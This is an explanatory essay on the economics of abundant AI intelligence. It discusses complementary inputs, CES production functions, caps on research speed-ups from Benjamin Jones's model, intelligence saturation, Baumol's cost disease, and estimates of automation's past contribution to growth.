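# What Becomes Scarce When Intelligence Is Abundant: Experiments, Hardware and Human Coordination

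## The question and the economic terms it needs

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra output that a laboratory, firm or economy gets from a little more intelligence while everything else it uses stays the same. Economists have long studied the marginal returns to labour, land and machinery, and the same question now arises for intelligence because AI systems do a growing share of mental work at a falling price. But producing a drug or building a power station also takes experiments, machines, energy and the agreement of other people. If those stay scarce, they may limit how fast progress happens.

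In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed thinking about intelligence in economic terms. His example was an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much. Amodei suggested treating intelligence like the pilots by asking of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?", and then looking for whatever becomes limiting when intelligence is very high. By intelligence he means a general ability to solve problems, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.

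What Amodei calls powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with a keyboard, a camera and an internet connection, and it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Benjamin Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that Amodei defines this AI as an input to the economy, and that its effect on the rate of progress remains an open question.

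Amodei guesses that five factors would hold such a country back. The first is the speed of the outside world, because people learn and build by acting on things that move at their own pace. Cells grow at a fixed rate, for example, so a cure for cancer may take some minimum number of years however clever its developers are. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, close to unpredictable. Even an incredibly powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's example is nuclear power, which he says works well but has had less impact because of regulation and misplaced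 fears. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light, which set the hardest limits.

An economy could in principle increase three of the five: experimental time, data and the speed of permission. Complexity and physical law are limits that no amount of spending can remove. The list includes few ordinary economic inputs. Computing power and machines appear only indirectly, through the slowness of hardware and the density of chips. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, look further ahead and expect that growth driven by AI would continue until production met limits such as land or energy, which have not recently been important constraints.

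### Complements, substitutes and the binding input

A factor of production is anything that goes into making something else, such as labour, land or capital. Amodei proposes counting intelligence as one too. A factor's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other factors held fixed. If an air force has ten planes and ten pilots, and each plane needs one pilot, an eleventh pilot adds no sorties, so the marginal product of pilots is zero. In real air forces, a second crew can fly a plane while the first one sleeps, so spare pilots add something, though less than spare planes would.

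Two inputs are complements when plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, as with planes and pilots. They are substitutes when it can, as with gas and coal in a power station that burns either. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. If σ is 0.5 and intelligence becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to machines, firms will use about 5 percent more intelligence per machine. They will spend a smaller share of their money on intelligence because its relative price fell by more than its use rose. If σ were 2, use would rise by about 20 percent and the share of spending would grow.

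The binding input, commonly called the bottleneck, is the one that would raise output most if there were a little more of it, given what is already available. Comparing a plane with a pilot requires a common measure, such as one percent more of each or a dollar more spent on each. Development economists use the same idea. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) looked for the constraint that most holds back a poor country's growth. Rodrik argues in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that because some constraints bind more than others, a government does best to find the most serious ones before it prescribes a reform.

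Some binding inputs have no market price. Nobody sells an extra year of follow-up in a clinical trial, yet a drug company would pay a great deal to have the results a year sooner. Economists call the value of one more unit of an input its shadow price, whether or not a market for it exists. When pilots are idle because a plane is missing, the shadow price of a pilot is zero, whatever the salary, and the shadow price of a plane is high.

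### A formula for two inputs

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs yields. The usual one for this problem has the same elasticity of substitution at every scale of production, and economists call it the constant-elasticity or CES function. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply it to an economy with a physical input and an intelligence input. With X for the physical input, I for intelligence and Y for output, it reads

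$$Y = \left[\,a\,X^{\theta} + (1-a)\,I^{\theta}\,\right]^{1/\theta}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\theta}$$

The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of the physical input. The exponent θ is the bottleneck parameter (Jones's notation; Kording and Marinescu use ρ), and it determines which kind of average of the two inputs gives the output. At θ = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean, and the inputs are perfect substitutes. As θ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, with σ = 1. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, with σ = 0.5. As θ falls towards minus infinity, output approaches the smaller of the two inputs and σ approaches zero, as in the air force where each plane needs exactly one pilot.

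An example from Jones shows how much output depends on this number. Two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is 1 whichever average applies. Then one input, here intelligence, grows while the other stays at 1.

| Intelligence | Arithmetic mean (θ = 1) | Geometric mean (θ = 0) | Harmonic mean (θ = −1) | Smaller input (θ → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1 |
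| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | 1,000 | 1.999998 | 1 |

The arithmetic and geometric means grow without limit, though the geometric mean grows much more slowly. The harmonic mean never exceeds 2 because, with a negative exponent, the term for intelligence is one divided by a growing number. That term shrinks toward zero, leaving output dependent on the physical input alone. The ceiling is then $a^{1/\theta}$ times X, which is 2 for equal weights and θ = −1.

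That ceiling can be low or very high, depending on θ and the weights. With equal weights, it is 4 at θ = −0.5 and 1,024 at θ = −0.1, where the inputs are still complements (σ is about 0.91). A limit that allows thousandfold growth would barely constrain an economy. At θ = −1, a physical input with a weight of one tenth allows a tenfold rise. Calling two inputs complements therefore implies that a ceiling exists, but showing that it is near requires much more measurement.

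### Three claims about abundant intelligence

People discussing this subject often conflate three claims: that further intelligence has no use, that its returns diminish, and that some other input now matters more. The harmonic column of the table helps distinguish them. At the start, each input has a marginal product of 0.5. When intelligence has reached 100, its marginal product has fallen to about 0.0002, while that of the physical input has risen to about 1.96, although the quantity of the physical input has not changed.

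Further intelligence is strictly useless only in the last column, where output equals the smaller input. Amodei mentions a softer version of this view, in which data or social factors limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He says Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern, though he doesn't think they fully hold it. He finds it implausible because he can name hundreds of scientific and social problems that a large group of very able people would solve much faster. A small marginal product is also a poor guide to the value of the whole stock of intelligence, since output in the harmonic economy would fall to zero if all the intelligence were removed.

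Diminishing returns are a weaker condition and much more common. They hold even in the geometric column, where each doubling of intelligence multiplies output by 1.41 with no ceiling. They can come from a shortage of other inputs or from intelligence itself, a distinction the economist Noah Smith draws in his newsletter Noahpinion. He notes that Ruxandra Teslo blames the slow economic effect of AI on governance and other frictions. The AI researcher François Chollet instead conjectures that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that improving it resembles "making the ball rounder". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that in many areas, such as forecasting elections, trained people already perform close to the limit that chance imposes. Relieving the frictions would restore the value of intelligence if Teslo is right, but only in part if Chollet is. Amodei's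 phrase "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" can mislead, because he mostly describes limits that come from outside intelligence. Of his five factors, only intrinsic complexity fits Chollet's explanation.

The third statement concerns the physical input, which in the example became nearly four times as valuable at the margin because intelligence was plentiful, while output was rising. A field can therefore have a severe bottleneck and still make record progress. Amodei expects very fast progress in biology, although its experiments are slow.

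### The argument in four premises

The case that scarce inputs will cap the value of intelligence needs four premises:

1. Output needs several inputs, of which intelligence is one.
2. Intelligence and the other inputs substitute poorly for one another.
3. AI does not itself supply the other inputs.
4. The other inputs grow slowly.

If all four premises hold, output eventually grows at about the pace of the slow inputs, however fast intelligence grows. The first premise is hard to dispute outside a few purely mental activities such as mathematics. The other three are empirical, and if any one of them is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too.

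Much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers concerns the second premise. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between their forecasts largely to the economists' view that production bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. The evidence on σ is indirect. Kording and Marinescu treat physical inputs and intelligence as complements in their main scenario, but the value they use is an estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing. That estimate is a reasonable stand-in, but it does not measure how well intelligence replaces machines.

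The third premise is open to doubt because AI may come to do a wide range of work. If AI can run the laboratory, build the robots and do the work that now waits for people, the physical input in the formula is no longer separate from the intelligence input, and a low σ between them matters much less. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the economist Charles Jones's forecast of slow growth on roughly this ground, and attributes the disagreement to differing beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be. Smith adds that data centres and robots are physical capital, which an economy can build more of by reinvesting part of its output. Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around some of the limits in the long run.

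Kording and Marinescu support the fourth premise by comparing growth rates. The price of having AI do a given task, such as generating text, halves roughly every six months, while capital input in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024 and the population grows by less than 1 percent a year. They write that the other inputs are "essentially stationary" compared with AI. However, those are past rates, and a country that badly wanted more of a scarce input might make it grow faster.

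In the harmonic example, if intelligence doubles every year and the physical input grows by 3 percent a year, both starting from 1, output reaches 2.68 after ten years, which is average growth of about 10 percent a year. Over the next ten years intelligence grows another thousandfold, but output grows by 3 percent a year.

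## Why returns to intelligence level off in research

When part of a research laboratory's work becomes cheaper, the laboratory can spend the savings on the rest of its work. The two-input formula leaves this out. Benjamin Jones, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, includes this reallocation in a model of research and development (R&D) and uses it to calculate how much faster a field could move if its machines became infinitely good. In his central example, progress would be a little more than twice as fast if those machines did only the work that machines do today.

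### Research as many tasks

Jones treats research toward any goal as a set of tasks. For a cancer drug, they include identifying a mutation, determining the structure of a protein, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. Output on task j is r(j), and the rate of progress is a CES average over all the tasks:

$$\dot Z = \zeta Z^{\varphi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0$$

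Z measures how far the field has come, for example the survival of patients with one heart condition or the productivity of a whole economy. The dot denotes the increase in Z per unit of time. The integral adds up the tasks, and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether progress becomes easier or harder as it accumulates, which matters only in the longer run. The bottleneck parameter θ is negative throughout, so the tasks are complements by assumption.

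People can do every task, and machines can do a share γ of them. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory has a fixed budget, pays market prices, and divides its money to make progress as fast as possible. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine yields at least as much per dollar as a researcher. M is the average productivity of machines on the tasks they perform, with less productive machines counting for more. AI can advance by doing its present tasks better, which raises M, or by taking over tasks from people, which raises γ.

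Suppose θ is −1, machines do half the tasks at $1 per unit of output, and people do the other half at $4. The laboratory makes the most progress when its spending on each task is proportional to the square root of that task's unit cost (for other values of θ, the exponent is θ/(θ−1) instead of one half). It therefore spends twice as much on each human task as on each machine task, and machines receive a third of the budget although they do half the tasks. If the laboratory spent everything on the machine tasks, the human tasks would go undone and progress would stop. If it produced the same amount on every task, it would spend too much on the expensive ones.

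Jones also puts the non-labour share of spending at about a third for R&D as a whole, because labour accounts for around two thirds in American and OECD statistics. He warns that much of that third goes on buildings and materials, which AI cannot obviously replace.

### Why the gain equals the machines' share of costs

If machines become 1 percent more productive, the laboratory can buy the same machine output for 1 percent less. If machines take up a third of its budget, this frees a third of 1 percent of the budget. Spread over every task, the saving raises progress by a third of 1 percent. Moving money between tasks adds nothing further for such a small change, because the laboratory had already divided its budget in the best way. The percentage gain in progress from a 1 percent improvement in machine productivity therefore equals the machines' share of costs. This gain is called the elasticity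 of progress with respect to machine productivity. It can never exceed 1, and it can be calculated from the laboratory's accounts.

The share falls as machines improve. When machines become 100 times as productive, the unit cost of a machine task falls to a hundredth, so spending on it falls to a tenth relative to a human task. Jones's formula gives the following path for θ = −1 and a starting share of one third:

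| Machine productivity (today = 1) | Rate of progress (today = 1) | Machines' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.23 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.68 | 14% |
| 100 | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.23 | 0.5% |
| Without limit | 2.25 | 0% |

The first doubling of machine productivity speeds up progress by 23 percent, but the hundredfold improvement from 100 to 10,000 speeds it up by only 9 percent. By then machines take so little of the budget that making them even cheaper saves almost nothing, and the laboratory spends nearly all its money on researchers, whose productivity has not changed.

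### The cap on progress

The limit of 2.25 comes from a formula that depends only on θ and s, the share of current spending that goes to steps that do not improve. The formula assumes that all the other steps become free.

The free tasks no longer limit progress. When a laboratory allocates its budget optimally, each task's share of the sum inside the CES brackets equals its share of spending. As in the two-input formula, a task with unlimited output contributes zero to that sum, so the sum falls to a fraction s of its original value. Progress depends on the sum raised to the power 1/θ, so it is multiplied by $s^{-1/|\theta|}$.

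The laboratory also stops paying for the free steps and puts its whole budget into the others. Spending on them rises by a factor of 1/s, and so does their output. Multiplying the two factors gives the cap:

$$\text{largest possible speed-up} = s^{-1/|\theta|}\times s^{-1} = s^{-(1+1/|\theta|)}$$

At θ = −1 this is $s^{-2}$. If researchers' pay is two thirds of spending and buys no more per dollar than before, each factor is 1.5 and the cap is 2.25. The first four cases below are Jones's, and the last combines two of them.

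| Steps that become free | Share of present spending left (s) | Cap at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks that machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Half of the tasks that machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |
| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18 |

The second case matters because AI is only one kind of research machine. If AI does half of the machine tasks while telescopes, chemicals and buildings stay as they are, infinitely capable AI speeds up progress by at most 44 percent. The largest figure, a 225-fold acceleration, requires every telescope and centrifuge to become infinitely productive along with the AI. If half of the machine tasks do not improve, the maximum drops to about 18-fold, even though AI has taken over nine tenths of what researchers do.

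The large gains come from moving down the table, as AI takes over more tasks. But the gains also depend on how good the machines are. In the laboratory with $1 and $4 tasks, machines that took over all the human work at their present $1 cost would speed up progress by 2.25 times, which happens to be the same figure as for infinitely good machines. If their output cost as much as a researcher's, taking over that work would not speed up progress at all.

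Jones also asks what would make AI transformative, which he defines as speeding up progress tenfold. Historians of growth commonly credit the industrial revolution with a 10- to 20-fold acceleration compared with the centuries before 1700. At θ = −1, if machines start with half the tasks and a third of the spending, they cannot produce a tenfold speedup at any level of productivity until they take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. At exactly half, the limit is a ninefold speedup. The productivity required then falls quickly, to about 100 times the starting level if people keep 40 percent of their present tasks and about 10 times if they keep 20 percent. Amodei's country of geniuses would therefore miss the tenfold mark, however many geniuses it had, if more than half of researchers' tasks could not be done on a computer.

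The share s varies widely between fields, so the same θ can mean very different caps. Jones expects a superintelligent AI to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. Drug development and particle physics, which depend heavily on experiments, might speed up only modestly.

These multiples describe the first jump in the rate of progress, and the later rate depends on φ. Where progress is exponential, as with productivity or transistors per chip, a burst of AI capability raises the growth rate more at first than later if φ is below 1. Jones thinks φ is probably below 1, citing *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). For the whole economy, he adds another bottleneck, because fast-moving sectors depend on slow ones.

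A modest acceleration would still be worth having. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year is a 44 percent speed-up, the same as in the second row of the table. Jones calculates that after 150 years it would make living standards about 50 times today's. At 1.8 percent, they would be about 15 times today's.

### How well researchers know θ

All these caps assume θ = −1 and are sensitive to that choice. With machines at a third of spending, infinitely good machines make progress 2.25 times as fast at θ = −1, 3.4 times as fast at θ = −0.5, and 86 times as fast at θ = −0.1. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, progress is 1.5 times as fast, and the gain comes entirely from hiring more researchers with the money saved.

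*Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) provides the most direct evidence. It estimated a production function of this kind separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that θ was negative in every field, with a median estimate of about −1. With so many fields covered, it is hard to believe that research tasks in general are easy substitutes for one another.

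But the inputs that varied in that study were people. It measures how far a strong contributor can make up for a weak one, whereas the argument about AI depends on how far abundant analysis can make up for a shortage of experiments. Jones says that the same analytic principles apply to both, but even if the statistical method carries over, the estimate of θ may not. A chemist can usually cover some of a colleague's work, while no amount of thought will produce a measurement that nobody has taken, so θ for AI and experiments could be lower than −1. It could also be higher if AI learns to predict results well enough to make many experiments unnecessary. Researchers also don't differ in ability by a factor of a million, so a CES function fitted to ordinary differences between people may be a poor guide to what happens when one input grows that much.

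Jones offers several other reasons to think θ is low. In many projects, one failed step ruins the whole, as when a building collapses because of a single bad calculation. This implies that θ is zero or below, because zero output on one task means zero output overall only in that range, but it is consistent with both −0.1 and −1. He also notes that Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of a computer system to the speeds of its parts, is a weighted harmonic mean, so θ is −1 by construction in that case.

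His most appealing argument comes from economics. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. He draws a similar lesson from telescopes and from AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures but has not by itself made drug design much faster.

This is good evidence against θ near 1. Whether it is also evidence against lower values depends on how much of research the improved task made up. If inverting matrices made up 1 percent of economic research, a billionfold improvement would speed up the field by only 23 percent even at θ = 0, where there is no cap. If it made up 10 percent, the gain at θ = 0 would be nearly eightfold, so the absence of such a gain would be evidence against θ = 0. The difference between θ = 0 and θ = −1 matters for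 AI because AI may improve many tasks at once. A series of small gains can multiply into a very large one at θ = 0, while at θ = −1 the cap limits their combined effect.

The economist Bronwyn Hall, who discussed Jones's paper, made a point that he also reports: computers transformed important parts of particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important research tasks there. New tools can create new human tasks, so s may shrink more slowly than a list of today's tasks would suggest. These arguments don't determine θ for AI in a particular field. Jones proposes experiments that vary the inputs to individual research tasks and measure the effect on the outcome.

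### What the saved money can buy

One of the two factors in the cap exists only because the laboratory can spend its savings on more of whatever remains scarce. Jones assumes that the price of these scarce inputs stays constant as the laboratory buys more. His justification is that R&D is about 3 percent of the economy and so has little influence on the general price of labour or capital.

That is a fair assumption for electricity or office space, but less so for inputs that hardly anyone outside research uses, such as experienced virologists, time on a particle accelerator, or patients with a rare disease who are willing to join a trial. One laboratory with better AI could outbid its rivals for these inputs, but if all the laboratories in a field have the same AI, they bid against one another, and much of the money they save goes to higher prices.

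If the supply of researchers does not increase, only the factor $s^{-1/|\theta|}$ remains, and the cap at θ = −1 falls from 2.25 to 1.5. In an intermediate case, where a 50 percent rise in spending brings 22 percent more research time and the rest goes on higher pay, the cap is about 1.84. Jones's 225-fold figure falls to 150 if the existing researchers can all move into the tasks that machines have not taken over, and to 15 if they are too specialized to move.

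Assuming a constant price could also be too pessimistic over a longer period. If demand for experiments stayed strong for years, universities would have a reason to train more people and instrument makers to build cheaper equipment, so the price of the scarce input might eventually fall. Jones limits the assumption to a world in which bottlenecks hold. If AI overcomes them, he writes, economists would need a model in which prices change throughout the economy.

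Spending shares barely reflect inputs without a market price, such as waiting time, so the formula gives these inputs too little weight and overstates how far progress can accelerate. A better calculation would use shadow prices, but they are much harder to observe than a laboratory's payroll.

### An economy with a physical and an intelligence sector

Kording and Marinescu, a neuroscientist and a labour economist, find a similar ceiling for the economy as a whole. Their main simulation holds the stock of physical capital and the total number of workers fixed, so nobody can buy more of the scarce input. Kording illustrates the idea in *Intelligence saturation* with a baseball batter. Even an infinitely smart brain would not let him reach every ball, because his muscles contract at a fixed rate.

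The model divides production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. Work belongs to the intelligence sector if people can do it remotely, so surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical, although all three require a lot of thought. Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital, and workers move freely to whichever sector pays more. Within the intelligence sector, AI replaces people easily, task by task. The elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, σ, is 0.6 (θ = −0.67), the value borrowed from manufacturing.

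That value gives output a ceiling. Workers who move from the intelligence sector to the physical one add to its output, but they share the same machines and buildings. With Kording and Marinescu's parameter values, raising the physical sector's share of the workforce from 30 percent to 100 percent increases its output by only about 70 percent. Once AI does all the intelligence tasks, the physical sector earns about 46 percent of income, and an unlimited further supply of AI would multiply total output by about 3.2. That figure is 0.46 to the power −1.5, which is the cap formula without its second factor. A laboratory with the same θ and the same cost share could multiply its output by almost 7 if it could buy more physical input at a constant price.

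The figure of 3.2 is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Kording and Marinescu chose the starting quantity of AI and the weight of the physical sector for convenience, and the ceiling on output depends heavily on σ. They try values of σ from 0.5 to about 0.9. With their weight of 0.2 on the physical sector, the ceiling is 5 times the physical input when σ is 0.5, 11 times at their preferred value, and nearly 10 million times when σ is about 0.9 (taking θ as −0.1).

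In the model, as AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers crowd into physical jobs, which lowers pay, but the additional intelligence output also makes each physical worker more productive, which raises it. In the baseline simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as automation nears completion. This pattern also depends partly on the choice of parameters. Kording and Marinescu set two of the weights to illustrate it, and with a heavier weight on the physical sector, wages rise throughout. Kording calls the later fall a possibility and not a prediction. A result that is easier to check against data is that, in their baseline case, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises.

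The fall in wages also disappears when the stock of AI keeps growing. In simulations that automate all intelligence tasks over five years, wages rise quickly and then level off if the stock of AI doubles every six months, and rise more slowly if it doubles every two years. Wages in the model are in units of output, so they already include the effect of lower prices. This answers a reader of Kording's post who objected that he should have looked at purchasing power because AI will make goods cheaper.

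Kording and Marinescu cite evidence from several other literatures that intelligence saturates. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, despite an enormous fall in the cost of computing. Research productivity has fallen in many fields. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and Bick and colleagues (2025) estimated a saving of 1.4 percent across all American workers.

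These findings are consistent with a shortage of physical inputs, but most have other explanations. Research productivity may be falling because the remaining ideas are harder to find, which Jones's model represents with φ, not θ. Savings from chatbots may have been small because few people had learned to use them well, and the American survey dates from late 2024, when the models were much weaker than today's. The record of computing is the best evidence here because it covers decades and a vast improvement in one input, though slow adoption could explain part of that result too.

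If σ exceeds 1, output has no ceiling. Kording and Marinescu simulate σ = 1.33 with the stock of AI doubling every two years. Wages fall before automation is complete, because people can easily replace physical goods and in-person services with virtual ones, which makes physical work less valuable. Afterwards wages recover and grow without limit. Once intelligence is abundant enough, doubling it nearly doubles output, although the physical sector produces no more than before. An economy that can easily substitute virtual products for physical ones therefore gains more output from AI, but its workers do worse during the transition.

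Kording says everything depends on σ, which has not been measured and may not be constant. He and Marinescu accept that technology could raise it by turning physical tasks into virtual ones.

Another reader of Kording's post questioned the premise that AI does not supply the other inputs. If robots today mainly lack intelligence rather than better hardware, AI would speed up the physical sector too. Figures in Kording and Marinescu show that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is now slowing. This is weak evidence against the objection, because hardware prices reveal little about how much more a robot could do with more intelligence.

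## Weak links across the whole economy

A laboratory that runs short of technicians can hire some from another laboratory, but a whole economy has no such reserve. If every firm wants more electricians at once, electricians' wages rise long before more electricians become available.

A weak link is a necessary task whose slow improvement holds back a whole product or economy. A bottleneck inside one project is a shortage at a particular moment, such as a hospital's wait for a second scanner, and money can often relieve it. Nursing is a weak link if a nurse can look after no more patients than a generation ago, because better scanners then do little to help the hospital treat more patients.

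The growth economist Charles Jones used the idea in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007) to help explain why incomes in the richest countries are more than 50 times those in the poorest. When inputs are complements, a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially. Firms also buy from one another, so the damage spreads. For instance, an unreliable power supply makes steel more expensive, which in turn makes power stations more expensive to build.

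### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why sectors where productivity hardly improves become relatively more expensive when productivity rises quickly elsewhere. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still takes four players as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or fewer people would become musicians, so concerts grow more expensive relative to factory goods.

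Its effect on growth depends on how easily buyers switch to the cheaper goods. Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size, and σ between their products is 0.5. Productivity in the fast sector grows by 7 percent a year, which doubles it about every ten years, and productivity in the slow sector stays the same.

| Years from start | Fast sector's productivity | Its share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
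|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 33% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 16 | 20% | 1.4% |
| 60 | 64 | 11% | 0.8% |

The fast sector improves as quickly in year 60 as at the start. But because σ is below 1, its share of spending shrinks as its prices fall, and overall growth approaches zero, the slow sector's growth rate. If σ were 2, buyers would shift spending toward the fast sector, and overall growth would rise toward 7 percent.

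Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest stage in a long process of machines taking over tasks from people. Each newly automated task raises the share of income that goes to capital. But capital also accumulates faster than the workforce grows, so what machines produce becomes cheap, which lowers that share. The two effects can cancel out, so that growth stays steady and workers keep a large part of income even though machines do more of the work every year.

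Growth then comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks. If σ is 0.5 and the machines' share of tasks rises from 50 to 75 percent, the same workforce covers half as many tasks. Each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and half as many slow tasks hold output back, so labour becomes four times as effective. Benjamin Jones's cap on research speed combines the same two gains.

### Double bottlenecks

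AI can help make goods and produce the ideas that improve them, and weak links can limit both. Slow tasks within research limit how fast a field advances, and slow sectors then limit how much the economy gains from that advance.

Suppose that infinitely good research machines speed up progress in one sector by 2.25 times, as in Benjamin Jones's central example, and that the sector accounts for a fifth of spending. If productivity was growing by 2 percent a year everywhere, it now grows by 4.5 percent in that sector and 2.5 percent across the whole economy. With σ at 0.5, the sector's share of spending falls to about 12 percent over the next 50 years, and the gain in overall growth shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to see in national statistics.

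The two limits can also reinforce each other. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, point out that an industry's success in innovation depends on complementary innovations by its suppliers. For example, a car maker with a new design still needs a better battery. They propose that American productivity growth has been disappointing since the 1970s partly because progress has been concentrated in electronics and information technology. On this account, uneven progress both slows research and reduces what the economy gains from it.

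### What infinite software would be worth

Charles Jones has since worked with Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford, on measuring these effects. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, begin their discussion of the future by asking how much richer the United States would be if the work that software does today had infinite productivity. If that work accounts for a fraction f of the economy, their formula for the gain is

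$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

As in the two-input formula, output then depends on everything else. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to a third of GDP, which is roughly the share cognitive work would have if it earned half of all labour income.

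| σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (one third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

The familiar 2 percent is therefore the result for σ = 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use in the rest of their work, the gain is less than half as large. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports on an article by Charles Jones in the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, in which replacing all cognitive labour, taken to be half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. That figure matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

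The calculation assumes "no other changes", so the programmers who now write software do not take other jobs, and nobody uses the free software to automate bookkeeping, design new drugs or run a warehouse. If the programmers and their equipment moved into the rest of the economy and were equally productive there, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4 percent. Leaving out new uses of software matters far more, because most of the value of very good software would probably come from tasks that software does not do today. The example shows that an unlimited supply of one cheap thing adds little by itself. It does not measure the economic effect of AI that can write any program, though the column for cognitive work comes somewhat closer to doing so.

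### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti then estimate how much automation has contributed to past growth. In their model, output requires a fixed set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The way a task is done changes over time, as when farmers who tilled the soil by hand began to use an ox and later a tractor.

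A firm automates a task when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so at the moment of switching it saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti express this as

$$g_{\text{TFP}} = (z + h) + s_K\,(m - h)$$

The left side is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. On the right, h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, m is the rate at which machines improve at theirs, and z covers all other sources of TFP growth. The capital share of income, s_K, measures how much of the economy benefits from the faster improvement of machines.

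In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and labour became 2.3 percent more effective each year. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks would by itself make labour 2.4 percent more effective each year, which leaves about −0.1 percent a year for z + h. With a capital share of 35 percent, machines must then have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In computer manufacturing, they improved 9.5 points a year faster.

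Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would have happened if no task had passed to machines after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, and those tasks would have become cheap. Capital's share of income would therefore have fallen from 35 percent in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, when the actual share was 42 percent. TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Most of the benefit from better machines came from applying them to more tasks.

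These estimates depend on knowing when machines took over each task, and no statistical agency records that. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each of them in each decade. For private business, it put the automated share at a third in 1950 and about 80 percent in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, z + h rises to 1.1 percent, and nearly the whole finding disappears. The estimates also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, which is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on these data.

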